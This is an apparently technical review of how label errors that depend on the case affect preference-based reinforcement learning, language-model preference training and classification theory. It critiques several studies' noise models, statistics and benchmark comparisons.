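Some of these splits reflect lasting differences between people rather than errors. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) had seven annotators compare stories by leading language models. They were unanimous when the difference in quality was clear. On close pairs, they often noticed the same features but weighted them differently, for example by valuing clarity over emotional immediacy. The Bradley–Terry formula gives each option a single value, so it treats such differences as random noise.

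Total reward may also be the wrong measure of value. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), Knox and colleagues found in 2022 that people's choices between clips follow regret more closely than total reward. Regret is how far a behaviour falls short of the best one available. Scripted teachers that add up the rewards in a clip may therefore differ from people on which pairs are close in value.

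The training method affects how often the judge errs. Many methods train several copies of the reward model and ask the judge about the pairs on which the copies disagree most. Mu and colleagues show that, under simple assumptions, these pairs tend to be nearly equal in value. If such a method raised the share of close pairs in the earlier example from 50% to 90%, the same judge's noise rate would rise from 21% to 34%. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CLARIFY*, instead train a network to find pairs that people can easily tell apart.

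### Four ways to make errors depend on the behaviour

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, compared several error functions with uniform noise. They describe their work as the first to bring feature-dependent noise into this field, but the Stoc teacher already made more errors on close pairs, and a simulated judge in *S-EPOA* already answered at random when two behaviours had nearly the same total reward.

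Their simulation starts with a perfect judge and then flips the answer with a probability N that depends on the pair:

- **Similarity noise** makes errors likelier when two behaviours look alike. One version is N = min(1, 1/D), where D is the squared distance between the recorded positions and actions. A pair with D = 10 has a 10% chance of a flip. Another version measures distance after a neural network has compressed each behaviour into a short list of numbers.
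- **Magnitude noise** depends on the difference in one feature, such as the force applied at the joints, on the theory that jerky movement is hard to judge.
- **Margin noise** flips the answers on the pairs that the reward model scores as most nearly equal. At a noise rate of 20%, it flips the closest 20% of pairs and leaves the rest alone. It is the counterpart of noise near the decision boundary in classification.
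- **Hybrid noise** ranks pairs by α times a similarity or magnitude score plus (1 − α) times a margin score, and flips the highest-ranking pairs.

Margin noise differs from human error in two respects. A person who cannot tell two clips apart is right about half the time, but the simulated judge is wrong every time. Closeness also depends on the learner's current scores instead of the true values. Early in training, a reward model may score a good walk and a fall as nearly equal. A human judge would get that pair right, but margin noise flips the answer that would have corrected the model.

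The magnitude noise formula gives a 50% chance of a flip when the two clips have equal force, a higher chance when the first has more force and a lower chance when the second does. If the clips come in random order, the chance averages 50%, so a noise rate of 10% to 40% requires another rule for choosing which pairs to corrupt.

### How the filter works and where it fails

Li and colleagues tested noise rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% on three simulated bodies that learn to move (Walker, HalfCheetah and Quadruped) and on three robot-arm tasks. Their main test used RIME, a 2024 method that filters out suspect answers while training the reward model. It keeps answers that fit the reward model's predictions and reverses some that strongly contradict them.

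For a definite answer, the clash is −ln p, where p is the probability that the reward model gives to that answer. Suppose the reward model scores two options 3 apart. A wrong answer then has a clash of 3.05 and a right one 0.05, so a cut-off of 2 separates them. If the scores are only 0.5 apart, a wrong answer has a clash of 0.97 and a right one 0.47, and the same cut-off keeps both. RIME can therefore catch many of the errors from uniform noise, which often fall on pairs with widely separated scores, but margin noise puts all its errors on pairs with close scores, where the cut-off misses them.

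The table shows the total reward after training with RIME, as the average and standard deviation over five runs. Higher is better, and the maximum is 1,000.

| Type of noise | Walker, 30% | HalfCheetah, 30% | HalfCheetah, 40% | Quadruped, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 363 ± 177 | 473 ± 83 | 309 ± 102 | 313 ± 194 |
| Similarity (direct distance) | 517 ± 228 | 381 ± 106 | 270 ± 161 | 214 ± 135 |
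| Magnitude | 625 ± 94 | 440 ± 86 | 114 ± 68 | 216 ± 70 |
| Margin | 498 ± 130 | 182 ± 114 | 2 ± 5 | 195 ± 118 |
| Hybrid of similarity and margin | 369 ± 169 | 295 ± 132 | 0.0 ± 0.1 | 156 ± 129 |
| Hybrid of magnitude and margin | 338 ± 201 | 403 ± 50 | 79 ± 73 | 130 ± 67 |

On HalfCheetah, 30% margin noise lowered the average by 291 points compared with uniform noise, more than four times the standard error of the difference. At 40% margin noise, the robot barely moved.

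The other two columns do not support a ranking of the noise types. On Quadruped, results under uniform noise vary so much between runs that the 118-point gap between uniform and margin noise is only 1.2 standard errors, and the largest gap in that column is about two. On Walker, both hybrids are indistinguishable from uniform noise, and magnitude noise did less harm. Li and colleagues suggest that RIME can learn to recognise errors that all fall on pairs with large forces.

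They also counted how often each of eight types of noise, including one designed to slip past RIME, gave a lower average than uniform noise on these three tasks:

| Noise rate | Comparisons with a lower average than uniform noise |
|---|---|
| 10% | 20 of 24 |
| 20% | 11 of 24 |
| 30% | 18 of 24 |
| 40% | 16 of 24 |

The result at 10% is one of the study's main claims, but none of those 24 differences reaches two standard errors. The eight comparisons on each task are also not independent, because they share the same five uniform-noise runs. If those runs happened to go well, uniform noise would look mild in all eight.

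The robot-arm tasks give better evidence at 10% noise. When the robot learned to press a button, the average was 3,806 ± 115 under uniform noise, 3,257 ± 170 under similarity noise and 3,215 ± 161 under margin noise. When it learned to use a hammer, similarity noise cut the average from 4,058 ± 824 to 1,378 ± 1,176. Results on the third task, sweeping an object into a hole, vary too much to rank most types of noise. Under uniform noise, the average rose from 1,331 ± 465 at a 20% noise rate to 1,718 ± 2,078 at 30%.

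These comparisons favour the hybrid of magnitude and margin noise because Li and colleagues tried several values of α for each task and noise rate and reported the "optimum", which ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. The averages vary so much that picking the most damaging of several settings exaggerates the damage.

### Methods without a filter

Li and colleagues also tested three methods that don't filter errors. On HalfCheetah with 30% margin noise, one of these, RUNE, scored 413 ± 40 and outperformed RIME, which filters errors and scored 182 ± 114.

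RIME came first of the four methods in 6% of the HalfCheetah settings, 37% of those on Walker and 44% of those on Quadruped. Four equally good methods would each come first 25% of the time, so RIME did better than chance on Walker and Quadruped. Li and colleagues take these results as a sign that filtering generalises poorly, but the evidence against RIME comes mainly from HalfCheetah.

RIME improved when the researchers gave it the type of noise in advance. In a test on Walker with similarity noise, they trained it only on the pairs least likely to contain errors. This beat ordinary RIME at every noise rate when they also gave it the rate. When they didn't, they discarded the half of the pairs most likely to contain errors, which helped at noise rates of 30% and 40%. A real project would seldom know this much about its judges' errors.

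### A judge who was wrong on 45.8% of pairs

In one case from the same study, the judge's errors did little harm. Li and colleagues replaced the scripted judge with Qwen2.5-VL, an openly available family of models that can interpret images. In CartPole, the program must keep a pole upright on a moving cart, and the judge must pick which of two pictures shows the pole closer to upright. In a second task, a robot arm must push a football into a goal. The researchers also trained with uniform noise set to each model's error rate.

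| Task and size of the judge | Wrong answers | Result with the model's answers | Result with uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 7 billion parameters | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole, 32 billion | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole, 72 billion | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Football, 7 billion | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Football, 32 billion | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Football, 72 billion | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

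The smallest model was wrong on CartPole almost as often as random guessing would be, yet training still produced a usable result. With uniform noise at the same rate, training failed completely. Most of the model's mistakes were on pairs of nearly identical pictures, such as two poles leaning at similar angles in opposite directions. Confusing these hardly affects which behaviour the reward model favours.

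A judge who tosses a coin on 91.6% of pairs and is always right on the rest has an error rate of 45.8%. Out of 1,000 pairs, this judge's answers are completely reliable on the 84 whose options differ most. Under uniform noise with the same error rate, about 38 of those 84 answers would be wrong.

Margin noise and the small model both put errors on close pairs, but they had opposite effects. The effects differed because the small model confused pictures that really were close, while margin noise puts errors on pairs that the learner has not yet learned to tell apart.

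The advantage does not extend to the larger models, whose CartPole results were worse than those under uniform noise. Li and colleagues ran the larger models with only one random seed, so these differences could be due to chance. The football results also suggest this, since the largest model made fewer mistakes than the middle one but led to a much lower score. None of the football runs solved the task.

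### Errors in preference data for language models

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to the comparisons used to train chatbots, but they disagree about how many are wrong. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a range of 20% to 40%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates from 1.4% to 47.8% across five public datasets, based on an automatic error detector.

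| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Estimated share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | people | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | language models | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | people | 39.0% |
| SHP | people | 47.8% |

Detectors of this kind flag labels that contradict a trained model's predictions, so they also flag reasonable minority opinions and correct labels that the model mispredicts. An estimate of 47.8% seems more likely to mean that the detector could not predict the people's preferences than that those preferences were hardly better than coin tosses.

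Pan and colleagues define the error rate as a function of the text, ρ(x), and argue that complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement. Their training method compares each rating with the ratings of similar texts and ignores a chosen share of the ratings that fit worst.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, propose an explicit formula. The probability that a comparison is flipped is

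ε = σ(ω · h + ω₀)

which has the same shape as the annotator formula of Yan and colleagues. The features h describe the length of the two answers, how predictable their wording is, and how far apart the model scores them. Long answers, for example, may tire a reader. The program estimates the weights ω while it trains the language model.

To test the method, Xu and colleagues drew a random version of the formula, flipped every comparison whose ε reached 0.8, and adjusted the weights to reach a chosen noise rate. The table gives results for a small language model trained on UltraFeedback. Accuracy is the share of clean test comparisons in which the model ranks the better answer higher. DPO, or direct preference optimisation, is the standard way to train on such comparisons without a separate reward model.

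| Flipped comparisons | DPO | DPO with estimated flip probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 73.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 70.8% |

The new method was as accurate with 40% of the comparisons flipped as with 20%, which suggests that the simulated errors were easy to undo. These errors follow a fixed rule, so a program that works out the rule can correct them, and the method does reverse its training signal wherever it estimates a flip probability above 50%. When people guess at random on close pairs, their errors can't be reversed this way. The results therefore probably overstate how well the method would correct human comparisons.

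Wang and colleagues assume that every pair has the same flip rate η. Their training formula corrects for a rate that the user guesses in advance, and they prove that the correction still leads to the right answer if the true rate is lower than the guess. The proof treats one pair at a time, so it should also cover rates that vary between pairs, provided none exceeds the guess. Their recommended setting corresponds to a guess of 44%.

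They also tested noise that depends on the pair. A trained reward model scored both answers, and the chance of a flip was the lower score divided by the sum of the two. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 10%, and scores of 0.6 and 0.4 give 40%. They then rescaled these chances to average 20% or 40%. The unscaled chance cannot exceed 50%, so for the average to reach 40%, either nearly all pairs must be close to that limit or the scaling must push some beyond it. The first case would resemble uniform noise, and the second would break the condition of the proof.

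A model's win rate is how often a judge preferred its answers to those of the model before preference training. At 20% noise, ordinary DPO had a win rate of 68.7% and the corrected version 77.9%. At 40% noise, the rates were 56.4% and 68.0%. When every label had the same 40% chance of being flipped, ordinary DPO's win rate was 62.0%, but that figure comes from only 100 prompts, too few to show that errors on close pairs did more harm than errors spread evenly.

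## What can be learned when the error rates are unknown

The corrected training formula for preference data needs an upper limit on the share of wrong labels, and a researcher who has only the labels must guess it. How much a bad guess matters depends on how the errors are distributed across cases. Under uniform noise, a researcher with enough labels can find the best classifier without knowing the error rate, but when error rates vary with the case, even unlimited data may lead to the wrong classifier.

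### Why uniform noise keeps the best classifier on top

Take a task with two classes, a classifier whose true error rate is R, and annotators who mislabel every case with the same probability ρ, below one half. The classifier disagrees with the annotator's label when exactly one of them is wrong. Its error rate measured on the noisy labels is therefore

noisy error = R(1 − ρ) + (1 − R)ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)R

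Since 1 − 2ρ is positive, a lower true error always means a lower noisy error, so the classifier that agrees best with the noisy labels is also the most accurate on the true labels. Diochnos credits this result to Angluin and Laird (1988). It holds for any set of candidate classifiers, even if none is perfect. If one is perfect, its noisy error equals the noise rate ρ, so the lowest noisy error in a large dataset estimates ρ.

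The price is a larger dataset. At 30% noise, classifiers with true error rates of 5% and 10% have noisy error rates of 32% and 34%, so a gap of five points shrinks to two. If there are N candidates and one is perfect, Diochnos shows that this many labels are enough:

2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2ρ)²)

Here ε is the true error rate the chosen classifier must stay below, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. For 1,000 candidate classifiers, with ε and δ both set to 5%, the formula gives about 8,500 labels when there is almost no noise, 53,000 at 30% noise and 848,000 at 45%.

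### How uneven errors change the winner

The derivation multiplies R by ρ, which is valid only if the classifier's mistakes are independent of the annotators' mistakes. Suppose instead that annotators mislabel case x with probability ρ(x), whichever class it belongs to. Each mistake the classifier makes on x then adds 1 − 2ρ(x) to its expected number of disagreements with the noisy labels. For the X-ray annotator, a mistake on a clear image adds 0.9, while a mistake on a blurred one adds only 0.2.

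The table compares two imperfect classifiers on the 800 clear and 200 blurred X-rays.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on clear images | 30 | 0 |
| Mistakes on blurred images | 0 | 100 |
| True error | 3.0% | 10.0% |
| Noisy error, uniform noise of 12% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Noisy error, X-ray annotator | 14.7% | 14.0% |

Under uniform noise, the better of the two classifiers has the lower noisy error. But with the real annotator's labels, the classifier that makes more than three times as many mistakes has a slightly lower noisy error. A perfect classifier would beat both, with a noisy error of 12%, because every mistake adds to this error.

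Even a perfect classifier can lose if annotators are wrong more than half the time on some cases. Suppose they mislabel 60% of the cases in a region that holds 10% of the data, and 20% of the cases elsewhere. Suppose also that the features settle the true label of every case. In the region, 1 − 2ρ(x) is −0.2, so mistakes there lower the noisy error:

| | Perfect classifier | Classifier that is wrong throughout the region |
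|---|---|---|
| True error | 0% | 10% |
| Noisy error | 24% | 22% |

Even with unlimited noisy data, a training algorithm chooses the second classifier, which has a 10% error rate. In the region, this classifier is right less often than the annotators, who are right 40% of the time. Collecting more labels of the same kind makes the algorithm more likely to choose the wrong classifier, which would also score better on a test set with the same noise.

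The news-story data suggest that such regions exist. At least one of three annotators was wrong on about 38% of the stories, and all three were wrong on about 10%. If each annotator independently has a 50% chance of error, the chance that all three are wrong is 1/8 and the chance that at least one is wrong is 7/8. So with independent errors and no error rate above 50%, all three would be wrong on at most a seventh of the 38%, or about 5% of the stories. Some stories therefore probably had error rates above 50%, unless their official categories are wrong or the annotators' errors were linked. Because the task had four categories, these stories would mislead a classifier only where annotators chose one wrong category more often than the right one.

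### When the best classifier and the ranking of cases survive

As before, η(x) is the probability that the true label is 1, and q(x) is the probability that an annotator answers 1. If the error rate is the same in both classes, the formula for q(x) becomes

q(x) − ½ = (1 − 2ρ(x))(η(x) − ½)

When ρ(x) is below one half, q(x) and η(x) lie on the same side of one half, so the more common label is also the more likely true label. Menon and colleagues use this to prove that the best classifier on the noisy labels is also best on the true ones, even when some cases are ambiguous. The proof requires equal error rates in the two classes, rates below one half on every case, and a free choice among all possible classifiers, so it does not cover a researcher limited to classifiers A and B. Menon and colleagues credit Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2015) with showing that the result still holds for a limited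 set if it includes a perfect classifier.

With finite data, the chosen classifier falls short of the best one. Its shortfall on the true labels can be up to 1/(1 − 2ρ_max) times its shortfall on the noisy labels, where ρ_max is the highest error rate on any case. That factor is 5 when the highest rate is 40% and 50 when it is 49%.

The result covers only decisions made at a threshold of one half. Suppose a doctor wants to treat every patient whose chance of pneumonia exceeds 20%. Menon and colleagues show that η(x) > t is equivalent to q(x) > t + ρ(x)(1 − 2t). In the X-ray example, the doctor should treat when annotators would answer "pneumonia" more than 23% of the time on a clear image, or more than 44% on a blurred one. Setting these thresholds requires knowing the error rates. Banks that weigh a missed fraud more heavily than a false alarm have the same problem.

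Noisy labels can also put cases in the wrong order. Suppose a blurred X-ray has a 90% chance of showing pneumonia and a clear one has a 70% chance. Annotators with error rates of 40% and 5% would answer "pneumonia" 58% of the time for the blurred image and 68% for the clear one, so a model trained on their labels would rank the less likely case higher. Menon and colleagues prove that the order survives if the errors meet these conditions:

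- The error rates depend on the case only through a score that puts cases in the same order as η(x).
- In each class, errors are most common where η(x) is near one half and become no more common as it moves towards 0 or 1.
- The gap ρ_1(x) − ρ_0(x) does not grow as η(x) increases.
- The two error rates add up to less than 1 for every case.

Annotators who struggle only with borderline cases could meet these conditions. The X-ray annotator does not, because blur can make an image hard to read even when the recorded features strongly indicate one diagnosis.

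Menon and colleagues also tested an existing algorithm, the Isotron, that can learn from such errors without estimating their rates. It alternates between adjusting the weights of a linear score and fitting an increasing curve that turns the score into a probability. They used images of handwritten 6s and 7s, removed those closest to the boundary between the digits, and flipped the remaining labels more often near the boundary. At a 16% flip rate, the Isotron and an ordinary least-squares classifier both reached about 99% accuracy. At 45%, the Isotron reached 80.9% and least squares 68.7%. The flips followed the pattern the theory assumes, so the Isotron's advantage might be smaller with labels from real annotators.

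### Errors that differ between the classes

Annotators often prefer one kind of mistake, as a radiologist does who would rather raise a false alarm than miss a tumour. In *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023), Im and Grigas study error rates that depend on both the case and its true class. They assume that ρ_1(x) + ρ_0(x) never exceeds a limit L, which is below 1, and prove two bounds:

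- Choosing the classifier that agrees best with the noisy labels gives a true error at most 3L above the best available, plus a term that vanishes as the data grow.
- For any method that uses only noisy labels, some task exists on which its expected error is at least L/16 above the best possible, however large the dataset.

The second proof uses two situations that produce the same labels. Each has some cases that are certainly positive, some that are certainly negative, and a third group that is ambiguous. For L = 0.4, the ambiguous group looks like this:

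| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that are truly positive | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Positives that annotators miss | 20% | 0% |
| Negatives that annotators call positive | 0% | 20% |
| Cases labelled positive | 50% | 50% |
| Best answer | positive | negative |

No algorithm can use such labels to tell the situations apart, and choosing the wrong answer lowers accuracy on the ambiguous group by 25 points. This happens even though no error rate here exceeds 20%, so keeping annotators' error rates well below one half does not solve the problem.

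Both bounds are proportional to L, but they differ by a factor of 48. At L = 0.1, the damage is guaranteed to be at most 30 percentage points, and in the worst case at least 0.6 points are unavoidable. Once L reaches one third, the upper bound is 100% and therefore useless in practice.

Im and Grigas conclude that elaborate corrections are unnecessary unless the researcher makes further assumptions. Their conclusion holds for worst-case guarantees but is a poor guide to performance on particular datasets. On the noisiest human labels in CIFAR-10N, a method designed for instance-dependent noise beat standard training by nearly eight points.

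The example also depends on the features not fully determining the true label. If they do, only one error rate matters for each case, and the best classifier for the true labels is also the best for the noisy labels if that rate is below one half. Most theoretical work on Massart and Tsybakov noise makes this simplifying assumption and treats the best answer for each x as its true label.

### Massart and Tsybakov noise

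Under Massart noise, annotators mislabel case x with probability ρ(x), which may take any value up to a limit b below one half. *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* (2021) gives the example of a cursive "e", which readers may mistake for an "a" far more often than they misread an upper-case Roman letter. The X-ray annotator also fits this model, with b = 40%.

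Researchers understand well how many labels a learner needs under this kind of noise, according to *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020). Finding the best classifier in a reasonable time is much harder, even for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. Until 2019, nobody knew whether a fast algorithm could get below 49% error when annotators mislabelled no case more than 1% of the time. That year, Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos published a fast algorithm whose error rate is at most slightly above b, the upper limit on how often annotators mislabel any case.

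In *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin*, Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of labels needed. They assume that no case lies within a distance γ of the true boundary. Their algorithm makes larger adjustments for cases close to its current boundary, and it needs about 1/(γ²ε²) labels to come within ε of b. The best known fast algorithms for uniform noise need about the same number.

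The fast algorithm's guarantee is weak when error rates are uneven. Suppose annotators mislabel 40% of the hardest 5% of cases and 1% of the rest. The overall noise rate is then about 3%, so a perfect classifier would disagree with about 3% of the labels. The algorithm is guaranteed only to find a classifier that disagrees with at most 40%, because the guarantee depends on the highest error rate and not the average. Actual results may be much better.

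No fast algorithm is likely to offer a much better general guarantee. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022) prove in *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* that the error a fast algorithm can achieve stays roughly proportional to b even when the best classifier is almost never wrong. The proof assumes that no fast algorithm solves the Learning with Errors problem, which experts widely believe to be hard.

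Algorithms can do better if the features follow a known distribution. If it is Gaussian (bell-shaped) and the boundary passes through its centre, a fast algorithm can come close to the best possible error. For other boundaries, the known running time is roughly the number of features raised to a power that grows as the target error gets closer to the best possible. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that either rejects the data or returns a classifier with a certificate that its error is close to the best possible. A researcher can then rely on the result without trusting the assumptions, although data such as photographs may well fail the test.

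Massart noise excludes cases on which annotators do little better than guess, such as X-rays so dark that almost nothing is visible. Tsybakov noise allows them if they are rare. In the version that Diochnos gives, the share of cases with an error rate of at least ½ − t must not exceed

A t^(α/(1 − α))

for every t up to one half, where A and α are constants and α lies between 0 and 1. With A = 1 and α = ½, at most 10% of cases may have error rates of 40% or more, and at most 1% may have rates of 49% or more.

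Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, settled how many labels this noise requires, a question that had been open for twenty years. With n labels and a set of classifiers of complexity d, the best method's error exceeds the lowest possible by an amount proportional to

(d/n)^(1/(2 − α))

apart from a term for the chance of failure. Halving this excess takes about twice as many labels when α is near 1 and four times as many when it is near 0. Their algorithm divides the cases into regions with roughly similar noise levels and limits the error in each region separately.

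The result concerns the number of labels, not the computing time. *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise* (2020) presents the first polynomial-time algorithm for linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, and it works for a broad family of feature distributions.

Human annotators can meet the Massart condition if every case is reasonably clear, and the Tsybakov condition if very hard cases are rare. Both conditions fail if some cases mislead most annotators, as in a region where they are wrong 60% of the time. Checking for such cases requires information beyond the noisy labels, and researchers have tried several ways to get it.

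### Cases that surely belong to one class

Some methods use anchor points, which are cases whose features leave no doubt about the true class. If a case is certainly pneumonia and annotators label it "pneumonia" 74% of the time, their error rate on that case is 26%. Under class-conditional noise, every other pneumonia case has the same error rate, so we can estimate the whole transition matrix from a few anchor points of each class.

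Under instance-dependent noise, an anchor point reveals the error rate only for cases like itself. Both situations in Im and Grigas's proof include anchor points, which do not help with the ambiguous group. Anchor points also tend to be easy cases. Someone who measured the X-ray annotator's error rate on textbook images would find about 5% and might wrongly apply that rate to blurred ones.

*MIND* (2026), which studies labels produced by models, extends the idea to several kinds of error. It assumes every case belongs largely to one of a few hidden groups, each with its own transition matrix. If correct labels dominate in each group and each group has its own anchor points, the noisy labels determine all the matrices.

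This assumption could hold for human annotators when their errors have a few distinct causes and some cases affected by each cause still have a certain label. If blur causes errors in reading X-rays, for example, some clearly blurred images must still leave no doubt about the diagnosis. Such images may exist for a large tumour but not for a faint one.

### Confidence scores

Another approach is to ask annotators how sure they are. Im and Grigas cite *Confidence scores make instance-dependent label-noise learning possible* (Berthon, Han and colleagues, 2021) as an example. Wang and colleagues, who model confusing images, describe the confidence score as the probability that the given label is correct.

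Accurate confidence scores would solve the problem. A case labelled 1 with 80% confidence would count as 0.8 of a positive, and one labelled 0 with 70% confidence would count as 0.3 of a positive. The average of these values over similar cases would be η(x), whatever the error rates.

Annotators would find it hardest to give accurate confidence scores on cases that mislead them, which is where researchers need the scores most. If annotators are wrong 60% of the time on some cases, an accurate score there would be 40%. But in a task with two classes, an annotator who thought a label had only a 40% chance of being right would choose the other one, so honest annotators report at least 50% on these cases.

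Confidence is informative on less deceptive cases. The diagnosticians who rated the same images twice were less confident where experts disagreed. But the paid freelancers who researched questions online became more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Wang and colleagues warn that such side information may be unrealistic in practice.

### A small clean sample

Researchers can also have experts check the labels of some cases. Zhu and colleagues combine a small checked sample with a large noisy dataset:

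1. Estimate ρ_1(x) and ρ_0(x) from the small sample, which has both the noisy and the checked labels.
2. Estimate q(x) from the large dataset.
3. Give a case the label 1 if q(x) is above ½ + ½(ρ_0(x) − ρ_1(x)), and otherwise the label 0.
4. Set aside the cases that are too close to this threshold for a reliable decision. Send the most informative of these to experts, or give them provisional labels that reflect the uncertainty.
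5. Train the final classifier on all the resulting labels.

The threshold in step 3 is the value of q(x) at which η(x) equals one half. It is 40% in the first situation from the proof by Im and Grigas and 60% in the second. Annotators label half of the ambiguous cases positive in both, so the method would correctly answer "positive" for these cases in the first situation and "negative" in the second. The checked sample provides the threshold, which the noisy labels alone cannot determine.

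Experts need more time to check cases when there are more kinds of case. About 100 checked cases are enough to distinguish a 60% error rate from 50% with reasonable confidence. If one kind of case makes up 10% of the data, a random sample would need about 1,000 checked cases to include 100 of that kind. A researcher who already suspects that certain cases are difficult can check those first.

This approach suits tasks where someone eventually learns the truth, for example from a biopsy. It is weaker when the experts see the same information as the annotators, since a panel may misread a blurred X-ray in the same way the annotators did. On matters of opinion, there may be no true label for the experts to supply.

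### Several labels per case

With two classes, three independent labels per case are just enough to determine the annotators' error rates. In the first situation, all three annotators would answer "positive" on 32% of cases in the ambiguous group above and "negative" on 38%. In the second, these figures would be reversed, so a researcher could tell the two situations apart.

This works only if annotators know something that x leaves out, such as how a patient looked in person. Annotators who see only x can't treat true positives in the ambiguous group differently from true negatives. If each answered "positive" half the time, three independent annotators would agree on "positive" for 12.5% of these cases and on "negative" for another 12.5%, whatever the true labels were. Such annotators also violate Im and Grigas's limit on the errors, because their two error rates on an ambiguous case sum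 to exactly 1.

More labels don't help with misleading cases, which annotators get wrong more often than not. A group of positives that annotators get wrong 60% of the time produces the same pattern of answers as a group of negatives that they get wrong 40% of the time. Methods that estimate error rates from agreement assume that people are mostly right, so they would treat both groups as negatives. Annotators who work separately can meet this assumption on ordinary cases, but not if they see the same wrong advice from an AI system.

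### How the features arise

Assumptions about cause and effect can sometimes replace extra labels. A person who writes a 5 decides on the digit before producing the pixels, so the true label causes the features. Images of the same digit should then form a cluster that an algorithm can find without labels, so annotators only have to name each cluster.

This could correct the labels in the region where annotators are wrong 60% of the time. If the region lies inside a cluster that holds half of all cases, it makes up a fifth of that cluster. Annotators would then mislabel 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28% of the cluster, and the majority label would be right for all of it, including the region.

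The assumption fails if the clusters do not match the classes. X-rays might cluster by blur or by the hospital's equipment instead of by disease. The assumption is also implausible where the label is a judgement about the features, as when annotators decide whether a comment is offensive. *MIND* makes a different causal assumption, about the errors. In its model, a case's features determine its hidden group, which determines how the true label turns into a wrong one. This describes annotators who misread certain kinds of case in a consistent way, but a researcher cannot confirm from the noisy labels alone that the groups are right.

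## Whether realistic errors change what a benchmark shows

In theory, uneven label errors can make the worse of two classifiers look better. This would matter most for benchmarks, which researchers use to choose between training methods.

Uniform noise is still a standard way to create a benchmark's wrong labels. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) uses it at rates of 20%, 50% and 80%. With ten classes and 80% uniform noise, an image receives its true label 20% of the time and any particular wrong label only 8.9% of the time, so the true label is still the most common among many similar images. Chong and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which networks performed well even with 100 randomised labels for every original one. Human errors at a rate of 20% did clear damage in the experiments on news stories, so the 2017 result does not show that label noise in general is nearly harmless.

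The argument for instance-dependent benchmarks is that human errors depend on the case, that simulated errors of this kind resemble human ones, and that training methods perform differently under them. Evidence from photographs, news stories and chess supports the first claim. The other two need separate tests.

If realistic errors lower every method's score by ten points, the choice of method stays the same. But if they shrink a method's advantage over plain training, or reverse the ranking of two methods, a benchmark with the wrong kind of noise is misleading.

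### How far simulated labels are from human ones

Gu and colleagues measure resemblance with the total variation distance. For one image, it is half the sum of the differences between two label distributions, p and q, over all classes k. For a dataset of n images, it is the average:

d = (1/2n) Σ_i Σ_k |p_i(k) − q_i(k)|

Suppose 90% of people call a photograph a cat and 10% a dog, while simulated annotators answer "cat" 80% of the time, "dog" 15% and "truck" 5%. The distance is the share of labels we would have to change to turn one distribution into the other, here (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05)/2 = 0.10. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no label in common.

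Gu and colleagues used the human labels of CIFAR-10H as the reference. Only 4.8% of those labels are wrong, a much lower share than in the labels from their pools of rater models. They therefore increased the share of wrong human labels to match each pool, and measured the distance from these adjusted labels to three kinds of simulated labels.

| Simulated labels | 13.0% wrong | 21.7% wrong | 52.4% wrong |
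|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 0.207 | 0.335 | 0.787 |
| Class-conditional noise | 0.196 | 0.320 | 0.766 |
| Rater models | 0.180 | 0.301 | 0.742 |

The rater models came closest at every noise level, but only by a small margin. At the lowest level, they reduced the distance by 13% compared with uniform noise and 8% compared with class-conditional noise. At the highest level, the reductions were 6% and 3%, and the confidence intervals for the rater models and class-conditional noise overlapped.

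If 13% of the labels are wrong in both datasets, the distance is 0, a perfect match, when the same errors fall on the same images, and 0.26 when the errors fall on entirely different images. The distance is 20% below 0.26 for uniform noise, 25% below for class-conditional noise and 31% below for the rater models.

A low distance is also a poor sign of realism. A simulated annotator who never makes a mistake differs from people only where people are wrong, so its distance equals the human error rate, which is 0.130, 0.217 and 0.524 at the three levels. Each of these is lower than every value in the corresponding column of the table, so the measure places an error-free annotator closer to people than any of the simulations.

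### Distances measured against different references

Islam and colleagues report much smaller distances for their benchmark, CILN, in which images are degraded before models label them. The numbers in brackets give the severity of the degradation on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Benchmark | Wrong labels | Reported distance to human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Rater models, low noise | 10.8% | 0.180 |
| CILN, frost (1) | 10.1% | 0.133 |
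| Rater models, medium noise | 19.4% | 0.301 |
| CILN, snow (3) | 19.4% | 0.227 |
| Rater models, high noise | 47.8% | 0.742 |
| CILN, low contrast (5) | 47.3% | 0.486 |

Islam and colleagues conclude that CILN is consistently closer to human labelling, but they appear to have measured the methods against different reference labels. Their distances for the rater models are identical to those of Gu and colleagues, including the confidence intervals, and Gu and colleagues measured against human labels with added errors. Islam and colleagues name CIFAR-10H as their reference and mention no added errors.

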